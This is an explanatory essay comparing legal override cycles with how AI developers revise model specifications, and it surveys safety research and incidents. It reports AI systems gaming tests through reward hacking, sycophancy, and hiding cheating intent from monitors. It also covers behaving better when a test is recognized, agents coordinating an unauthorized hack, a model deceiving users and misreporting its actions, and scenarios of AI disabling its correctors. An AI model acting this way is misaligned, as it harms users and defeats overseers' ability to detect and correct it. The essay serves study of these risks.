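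The lockdowns worked by making the growth rate, a, negative. They reduced contact so much that each infected person infected fewer than one other on average, so infections fell whether or not anyone had up-to-date figures. The British lockdown only just achieved this, with an estimated 0.97 new infections per infected person. An injunction can do something similar in law, as it did at Tellico.

But reported active cases kept growing after lockdown, peaking at about 8 times their lockdown level in Italy and 10 times in France. Casella calculates that a country with 5,000 intensive care beds can cope with 125,000 active cases if 4 per cent of them need a bed. If cases will still grow eightfold after lockdown, the government has to impose it at about 15,600 cases, when seven-eighths of the beds are still empty. Casella warns that politicians without mathematical training may find this hard to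 understand until it is too late.

### What the equations leave out

The equations assume someone is measuring the error. If nobody notices it, T has no upper limit, and even a slowly growing error can become large. An error that doubles every five years quadruples in an extra decade of neglect. The median delay of 4.64 years excludes errors that nobody noticed.

They also assume that everyone agrees on which reading has zero error. In the example of the labor statute, the House and the president would correct a reading of 6 in opposite directions. The FCC's reversals on net neutrality came from changes in who ran the commission, though they resemble the swings of an overcorrected system. Gentler corrections or faster information would not have settled the disagreement.

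Finally, a and k are fixed in the model, but real interpreters respond to whoever is correcting them. Judges may choose a reading just close enough to the legislature's view to avoid an override, which keeps the visible error small without bringing it to zero. After Congress widened the definition of disability in 2008, management lawyers advised employers to list more tasks as essential to each job. The correction reduced one error but gave employers a reason to create another, and only the reduction would appear in the equation.

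## How AI developers revise a model's objectives

AI developers write a behavior specification describing how they want their models to behave, train the models to match it, and amend it when they want something different. The two best-known specifications are the Model Spec from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model, Claude. Developers can amend a specification much faster than Congress can amend a statute. But a model gets its behavior from training, which can go wrong even when the specification is right.

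### What the specifications contain

OpenAI published its first Model Spec in 2024 and the current version on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group from many departments approves the final version. The drafters usually describe behavior up to three months ahead of what the models do, so part of the difference between the text and the models' behavior is deliberate.

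Many of OpenAI's rules for its models are defaults, which users and the businesses that build on the models can change. A smaller set of hard rules applies to everyone. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one ranked higher in a "chain of command". It should refuse a user's request for help making a bomb, which a hard rule forbids, but grant a request for a comic insult, because the rule against abuse is a default.

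Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. The first, from 2023, gave Claude instructions for avoiding harmful or unhelpful answers, but Claude struggled to apply them to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). The new one explains at length why Anthropic wants Claude to behave in certain ways, though it keeps a few absolute bans, such as one on helping to make biological weapons.

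The two documents are also meant for different readers. OpenAI wrote the Spec mainly for people, so that they could argue about it. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, point out that the 84-page constitution names Claude as its main audience. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) also lists "several Claude models" among its authors, which is a little like having judges help draft the statute they will interpret.

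### From text to behavior

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. Engineers first train a base model on examples of good responses. They then give it prompts, score its answers, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it fits the Model Spec and whether users like it.

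The weights on these signals matter as much as the text of the Spec. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 for following the Spec and 5 for pleasing users, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the Spec counts for 80 per cent of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. With the same Spec but equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5.

Anthropic uses its constitution to create artificial training examples and to rank Claude's responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026).

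A model generally answers questions from what it learned in training, without looking up the specification as a judge would a statute. Some training methods teach a model to recall the relevant rules and reason about them before answering. OpenAI says these methods help but are not a complete solution, because a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then go wrong in a new situation.

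The current Spec asks the model to follow both the letter and the spirit of its instructions, and to ask for clarification when it needs to. This is an advantage over the legal process, because a court can't send an unclear statute back to the legislature. But the model asks the user, so the people who wrote the Spec may never find out that their wording was unclear.

### Testing the result

In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of tests that tries to cover as much of the Spec as possible with a small number of examples. In OpenAI's results, the later GPT-5 models had compliance rates in the mid-to-high 80 percent range. The tests include situations that may rarely arise, so these rates don't measure how often the models comply in everyday conversations. The tests also cover only text conversations, not agents, which are models that take actions such as editing files. *SpecEval* (2025), an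 outside study of whether models follow their developers' specifications, also reports significant gaps.

A newer method, deployment simulation, is meant to predict how often a model will misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, its forecasts for GPT-5.4 got the direction right in 12 of 13 comparisons. Forecasts based on deliberately difficult prompts were right in 7, about as many as guessing would get. But OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Such behavior could still occur thousands of times a day on a service that handles a billion messages daily.

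### How OpenAI amended the Spec

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record updates to the Spec in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. The October 2026 version followed ten weeks later. Congress amended the typical provision affected by an override about once every eleven years. Comparing a whole document with a single provision exaggerates the difference in pace, but the difference is still very large.

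The October 2026 amendment reorganized OpenAI's Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI made the change because models now take more consequential actions and therefore need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The company also added guidance on human oversight and on using what a model knows about a user, and dropped most of its detailed rules on style.

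This resembles an updating override, since OpenAI was adapting the text to new circumstances rather than rejecting a particular misreading. The August update, a smaller example, removed guidance written for older models that did not reason before answering. The Spec once included an instruction for models to show their work on difficult calculations, but newer models learn to do this in training.

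Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show the model or the reader what to do in a hard case. He also noticed that the rule on controlling side effects had moved from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. This change may make little practical difference, but someone who read only the five values would not have guessed it.

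Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI asked the public where they disagreed with the new balance. American agencies normally have to ask for comments before finalizing a rule. OpenAI has used public feedback in earlier revisions, but it isn't required to wait for any.

### The legal loop and the developer's loop

OpenAI compares the Spec to a written constitution together with case law, because no text can anticipate every case. The six steps of the override loop apply fairly well to revising a model's objectives.

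| Step | Statute | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Enactment | Legislature passes a law | Developer approves a specification and trains a model on it |
| Dispute | Somebody sues over an unclear case | A user makes a request that the text doesn't settle |
| Ruling | A court chooses a reading | The model responds |
| Detection | A losing party or agency objects | Users, testers or automated monitors notice a problem |
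| Amendment | Legislature changes the text | Developer changes the text, the training or the model's standing instructions |
| Application | Courts follow the new text | Developer releases the changed model |

The biggest difference is that one company, OpenAI, writes the Spec, trains the model, runs most of the tests and decides which results count as errors. Congress would have similar power if it also educated the judges and graded their opinions. The company at least knows what its drafters meant, while courts often have to guess what legislators meant. But if the drafters want something bad, there is no independent court to hold them to their earlier promises.

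Developers also face no outside veto players. In the model of the labor statute, a developer is more like the British government than Congress. If it wants the rule at 4, it can move it there, whether the old rule was a mistake or a fair compromise. Publishing the text restrains the company somewhat, because people can see what has changed and complain. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) says that little independent guidance exists for writing these documents, and lists eight open problems.

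Unlike a court ruling, a model's response has no authority over later responses, but every copy of a model has the same training and will tend to make the same mistake. The developer can replace all those copies within about a day, whereas thousands of judges each have to learn about an override. Some old versions stay in use, though. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October 2026, businesses could still build on it, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

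### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-documented correction of this kind took about five days. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

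OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, published on 2 May, said the update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

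The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. But none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the other results were positive. Asking users whether they liked the model was a particularly weak check, since users are likely to say they like a model that flatters them.

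The problem was clear by Sunday. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. This took around 24 hours, while the median legislative override takes more than 300 times as long.

The Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so OpenAI had no misleading text to correct. It promised to change how it trains and tests models. It would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy, and treat behavior problems as a reason to block a release, even when the measurements look good. The legal equivalent would be replacing the judge while leaving the statute unchanged, which Congress can't do. This case suggests that counting amendments to a specification would miss many important corrections.

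OpenAI acted quickly partly because users complained loudly. In June 2025, automated monitors caught a different problem in an update to a smaller model, and the company withdrew the update in less than a week. A less conspicuous mistake lasted 25 days. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced how long one of its models would think in its "Extended" setting, and it restored the old level on 4 February. All three problems were probably easy to fix once found.

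The pressure toward flattery remains. On the day it published the October 2026 Spec, OpenAI updated the version of GPT-6 that free users get, partly to make it less flattering.

### Research that borrows from law

Researchers compared AI objectives to legal texts well before companies published specifications. In 2018 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behavior, is like an incomplete contract. No contract can cover every event. If a company pays a worker to carry boxes across a room and a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. Law and custom supply the missing term. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes lacks this background and may knock the vase over. The paper, which is theoretical and includes no experiments,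 proposes building systems that can fill such gaps as people do.

Today's language models know a great deal about law and custom, so they fill gaps better than the robot in the example, but they can still fill the same gap in different ways. Luxi He and colleagues studied this in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They took 5,000 scenarios from real conversations with chatbots and had a panel of AI models, standing in for reasonable judges, decide whether responses complied with written principles. They then tested two remedies from law, rewriting the rules that caused disagreement, as a legislature or agency might, and telling the panel how to interpret the rules, as courts do with canons of interpretation. Each made the panel's judgments significantly more consistent.

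Consistent interpretation is useful because a developer can't tell whether a model has broken a rule if reasonable readers disagree about what the rule means. But a panel of readers can agree on a meaning that the drafters never wanted. The Supreme Court's assumption that Congress uses a word the same way throughout federal law also makes interpretation more consistent, yet this assumption is especially common in decisions that Congress later overrides.

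In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (January 2026), Noam Kolt and colleagues propose a broader research program in which AI systems would obey the content of the law, use legal methods of interpretation, and borrow legal structures for handling problems of trust. Having AI systems obey the law would partly address the lack of veto players, because a company can't rewrite a public law when it becomes inconvenient. The model's objectives would also inherit the slow pace at which statutes are corrected. The paper is mainly a research agenda, so it can't show how well any of this works.

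### Does old behavior survive retraining?

Courts often go on citing decisions that Congress has overridden, and retraining can also leave old behavior in place. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an example in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. A model they trained learned to cheat on programming tasks and began to misbehave in other ways. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in chat, but much of the misbehavior remained when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training worked better. The researchers had deliberately given the model information about cheating, so the experiment doesn't show how common these problems are in released models.

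A revised model that keeps its old behavior in some situations resembles the lower courts that applied the ADA amendments to one part of the definition of disability and kept the old test for another. In both cases the correction took hold where somebody had spelled it out, but the causes differ. Judges miss an override because a database hasn't flagged it or a lawyer hasn't read the new text, and a better database would help. A model has no list of old rules that anyone can mark as superseded, so its developer has to guess which situations still bring out the old behavior and test those.

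Later training can also undo an earlier correction. *Language Models Resist Alignment*, a 2025 paper by Jiaming Ji and colleagues, found that further training on a fairly small amount of other material tended to move models back toward the behavior learned from their original, much larger body of training data. The effect was stronger in larger models. Legal precedents, by contrast, don't usually regain their force on their own once courts have truly stopped following them.

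Restoring an earlier version of a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, avoids the effects of the faulty training because the earlier version never went through it. This works only if a good earlier version exists, and the developer loses any improvements that came with the update.

### Do models behave differently under test?

Judges who expect Congress to override a ruling may choose a reading that Congress is more likely to accept, so a lack of overrides is hard to interpret. Good test results are similarly hard to interpret if a model can detect that it is being tested, because it may behave differently during tests.

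In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, published a study of training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. The training greatly reduced this behavior in tests, but the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the models broke rules less often if they recognized a test and more often if they did not. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognizing that they were being tested.

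This also makes it hard to compare one model with the next. If a new model takes fewer improper actions than the old one in simulated workplace tasks, we can't tell from the simulation alone whether it really improved or just recognized simulations more often.

Recognizing a test does not prove that a model is trying to fool anyone. Many tests are artificial, and a person might also act differently in a situation that seemed staged. A model may recognize a test without mentioning it, so counting how often it mentions being tested gives only a rough measure of how often it recognizes a test.

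A model that behaves well only under test differs from a judge who gives way to Congress. The judge issues a real ruling, so everyone affected gets the more moderate result, but the model's users get no benefit from its good behavior in tests.

OpenAI has tried to deal with this partly through the text of its Spec. Under the October 2026 version, GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when a task looks like a simulation or an evaluation, unless explicitly told otherwise. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects. A more basic difficulty is checking whether the model follows the rule when it does not recognize a test. Deployment simulation may help, since tests built from ordinary conversations should be harder to recognize, but realistically simulating the tools that agents use is still a challenge.

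## When AI errors are fast, large or irreversible

OpenAI was able to undo the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users within days because users noticed the problem, the harm built up gradually, and the company could still replace the model. If any one of these conditions had been missing, amendment would have worked much less well. Some researchers expect the most dangerous AI errors to arise when at least one is missing.

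### The argument that iteration fails

Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) argues that if this works for AI, people will probably survive, because they can fix the problems they see. If AI does kill everyone, he thinks the most likely reason is that this process broke down. He concludes that people who want to reduce the risk should focus on the ways it could break down.

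That is advice about where to work, and it doesn't show that iteration will fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, makes a stronger claim. He argues that a sufficiently powerful AI that escaped control could kill everyone, so people would have to succeed on the "first critical try". He doesn't say the problem would be impossible with a century and unlimited retries.

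Applied to the amendment of AI objectives, the argument has three premises:

1. Some errors spread faster than developers can detect and correct them.
2. Some errors do most of their harm at once.
3. Some errors disable whoever would correct them.

If so, repeated amendment can't be the only safeguard. The argument holds if just one of these premises is true of one sufficiently serious error, so a long record of successful corrections doesn't refute it.

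### How cheating spreads among AI agents

The best evidence on speed comes from experiments on reward hacking, or earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. Agents had instructions not to write special code to get past a test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent could cheat, for example, by writing code that gave the wrong answer only for the input in the faulty test.

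Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of their code. An automatic system labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted a single cheater in each. Every agent could see the unlabeled code of six neighbors. When the honest agents kept quiet, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later, a rate that doubles cheating about every two rounds. Under the stability condition for delayed corrections, gradual adjustments would have to take effect within about three rounds to keep up. A round lasts only as long as an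 agent takes on one programming problem.

In one experiment, catching cheats didn't stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw it cheated anyway. Overridden court decisions linger in much the same way. A faster detector would have made little difference in the experiment, because detection was already fast and almost perfect.

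Warnings from honest agents worked better, provided they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82 per cent copied one the system had already accepted. In a separate experiment with unlabeled code, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two warnings.

These results probably exaggerate how fast cheating spreads in ordinary work. An honest agent could never pass all the tests, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Most of the experiments also used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

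The cheating was also easier to contain than one would expect from the headline figures. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In another experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again later in the same conversation, but a new agent given only their notes was barely more likely than usual to cheat. The cheating seems to have depended mostly on the shared record and the conversation, both of which a developer can clear. It's still unknown whether a cheat that got into training data would do more lasting damage.

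Agents have also coordinated harmful behavior outside experiments. In 2026, OpenAI agents used an unauthorized message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### Faster progress at Anthropic

Developers also have less time between one model and the next. METR, which evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

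The estimate is uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to help from AI.

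When models improve faster, tests and corrections go out of date sooner, though errors don't necessarily grow faster. Suppose a developer takes three months to evaluate a model and correct its faults. If the pace of improvement has doubled, the newest model will by then be as far ahead of the evaluated one as it would previously have been after six months.

Measurement may be getting slower at the same time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for risks from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed that threshold by 15 July, but METR published this almost four months later. METR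 agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low, so the delay probably did no harm this time.

### Harm that comes all at once

An agent with access to a company's servers can delete the only copy of its records in seconds. The developer can retrain the model the next day to protect other companies from the same error, but retraining can't restore the lost records, however soon after the deletion it happens.

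Hardly anyone disputes that AI can cause accidents like this, but people disagree about whether it could cause one so large that nobody would be left to learn from it. Yudkowsky's argument depends on that possibility. It doesn't imply that nobody can learn anything useful beforehand, though people sometimes read it that way. The engineers who landed the first astronauts on the Moon also had one critical try, and they had tested most of the equipment on earlier flights.

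The main question is how much people can learn about a strong system by studying a weak one. A model that is too weak to be dangerous may also be too weak to recognize a test or hide a mistake, so its good behavior is little evidence of how a model that can do both will behave. But developers can also study a strong model while they still control it, by limiting its permissions or slowing it down.

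*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a reply to Wentworth, considers a hopeful case in which developers have a fairly powerful AI that is more or less under control and accepts correction in situations like those in its training. It asks whether they could carefully improve the AI until it accepted correction everywhere. The essay defends iteration, but its endorsement here is fairly weak. It calls its own discussion "somewhat rambling and unsatisfying" and says that trying to build a superintelligent AI of this kind would be reckless and would probably fail.

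### Errors that disable the corrector

Wentworth's optimism about iteration applies only as long as people can see the problems, and some corrections make problems harder to see. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues, who used a monitor to read a model's written reasoning and detect reward hacking. When they also used the monitor to penalize cheating in training, models under strong pressure to score well kept cheating but learned to get past the monitor by not writing about their intention to cheat.

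Legal errors can make themselves harder to correct too. If a court misreads a voting rights statute and makes it harder for a group to vote, that group has less power to elect legislators who would override the ruling. But the damage is usually partial, since other voters and legislators can still object.

An AI error could be worse if the model controlled the means of correction, for example by running the monitoring software or being able to copy itself to computers its developer didn't control. In September 2026, OpenAI was still able to cancel a model that worried its testers, so developers haven't lost that control in general. There is strong evidence that AI errors can keep people from noticing them, but much weaker evidence that they can stop people from acting once they know.

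### The case for deploying in stages

Developers reply that they can only learn how a model behaves among real users by releasing it to them. OpenAI has long called its version of this approach iterative deployment. The GPT-4o episode supports their argument, because users exposed a problem that OpenAI's tests had missed.

Early errors should also be small, since a model with limited abilities can usually do only modest harm. Developers can learn from these errors before they build something more capable. AI can also shorten the delay in correcting errors by reading code and conversations far faster than people can, as Vaid's AI reviewer did.

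In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of developers and governments, and that good choices can make it "very small". He expects AI systems to be among the best defenses against AI that other people build carelessly or use maliciously. He considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead.

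This reply is convincing for most of the errors developers have dealt with so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects, but objects that Amodei asserts this will continue without arguing for it. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

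Early errors can also be large, because even a weak model can do a lot of harm if it reaches hundreds of millions of people almost at once, as the GPT-4o update did. Developers get the benefits of staged deployment only if they actually release the model in stages.

Amodei doesn't rely on amendment alone either. He writes that developers must be willing to hold a model back when something looks wrong, and that they now need to slow down. So people agree that amendment can't be the only safeguard, but disagree about how much protection the other safeguards have to provide.

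### Matching remedies to failures

Each of these remedies restores something that correction by amendment needs:

| What goes wrong | Remedy | What it restores | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm begins before anyone finds the error | Review before release | Time to find the error | People wait longer for useful models |
| The error reaches everyone at once | Limited deployment | A small error to correct | Rare faults take longer to appear |
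| The damage is permanent | Caps on irreversible actions | The ability to undo the harm | Slower work and more approvals |
| The error spreads while people deliberate | Automatic suspension | A pause in the growth of the harm | False alarms |
| Nobody notices or complains | Scheduled review | A limit on how long an error goes unexamined | Staff time, even when nothing is wrong |

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but canceled it in September. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), it could also give inaccurate accounts of what it had done. This was a good reason to block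 the release, because a model that misreports its own actions makes later errors harder to find.

The cancellation shows that a developer will sometimes give up a major release because of its own test results, but not how many faults those tests miss, especially when models can recognize the tests. Canceling a release also leaves open what the model might do inside the company. Jain said OpenAI wants its internal development to be safe too.

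Holding a model back can be expensive. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the technology was. This expense gives a company a reason to judge its own models leniently, so outside reviewers are useful. A review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the size and framing of a survey it relied on. Amodei now wants the law to require companies to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees.

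**Limited deployment.** Suppose a developer first releases a model to 1 per cent of its users. If a fault does the same harm to each user, this cuts the harm by 99 per cent. But if the harm spreads and doubles every day, it will reach the level at which a full release would have started in less than a week.

Rare faults also take longer to appear in a small trial. A fault that occurs once in 200,000 messages would appear about five times a day in a trial with a million daily messages, but only about once every three weeks in a trial with 10,000. Developers therefore have to choose between limiting an error's scale and finding it quickly.

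A developer can let an agent move files to a folder that empties after 30 days, but require a person to approve permanent deletions, large payments and messages to the public. Like an injunction that stops a valley from being flooded, these limits on irreversible actions preserve the chance to correct a mistake, even if nobody knows in advance what the mistake will be.

However, somebody has to identify the irreversible actions, and a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to one. People who approve hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them. A cap is probably most useful when it covers only a few serious actions.

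**Automatic suspension.** *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain research and development. Other developers would hear about the result and pause related work too. They would resume only after analyzing the danger, taking precautions and meeting certain safety thresholds.

This reverses the default in legislation. A court's misreading stays in force until enough people agree to change it, whereas a suspended activity stays stopped until somebody shows it is safe to continue. So while people disagree, they have to wait, but the harm doesn't grow in the meantime. If other developers also stop, the one that reported the danger loses less ground to them. But in one version of the proposal, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure, so a company that expected to gain from continuing might well continue.

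A suspension triggered by monitors would also stop a lot of harmless work. If a monitor checks a million tasks a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, it interrupts 1,000 harmless tasks. Developers may respond by making the monitor less sensitive until it misses real problems. And a suspension protects against a model that disables its correctors only if the model can't access the suspension controls.

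Stopping the agents may not be enough if they resume with the same shared record. Vaid suggests labeling code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which would keep many cheats from being accepted. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

Scheduled reviews, like statutes with expiry dates, can catch errors that nobody has complained about. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes rules proposed by Anthropic that would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, six months now brings roughly as much change as a year used to, so a fixed schedule offers less protection.

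Companies can review their models more often than a legislature can reconsider the rules for them. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. A law that sets a maximum interval between model reviews and lets an agency shorten it would need fewer amendments.

### How much time a delay buys

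A developer that can't correct errors faster can try to introduce new ones more slowly. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it.

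Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated how far each wait would postpone two milestones if it stayed in place throughout the coming period of rapid progress:

| Waiting period | AI that matches the best human AI researchers | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
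|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3½ to 5 months later |

The six-week delay has a much smaller effect in the same model, postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research, which is most of the work that leads to better models, continues during the delay. A waiting period applies to each new model, which is probably why two weeks of waiting can eventually add up to four. All these figures are medians from very uncertain forecasts.

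Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is describing how much ground Anthropic loses by delaying, while Lifland's figure is for how much time the delay gives everyone else. Both can be right, in which case a company that delays voluntarily seems to give up a lot of ground for very little extra time. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, resuming slowly if China refused to take part.

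The forecast doesn't account for what Anthropic fixes while it waits. Postponing a dangerous capability by three days achieves almost nothing if developers are no better prepared when it arrives. Six weeks of security work could be worth much more than the delay if it prevents someone from stealing a model, because no developer could correct the stolen copy.
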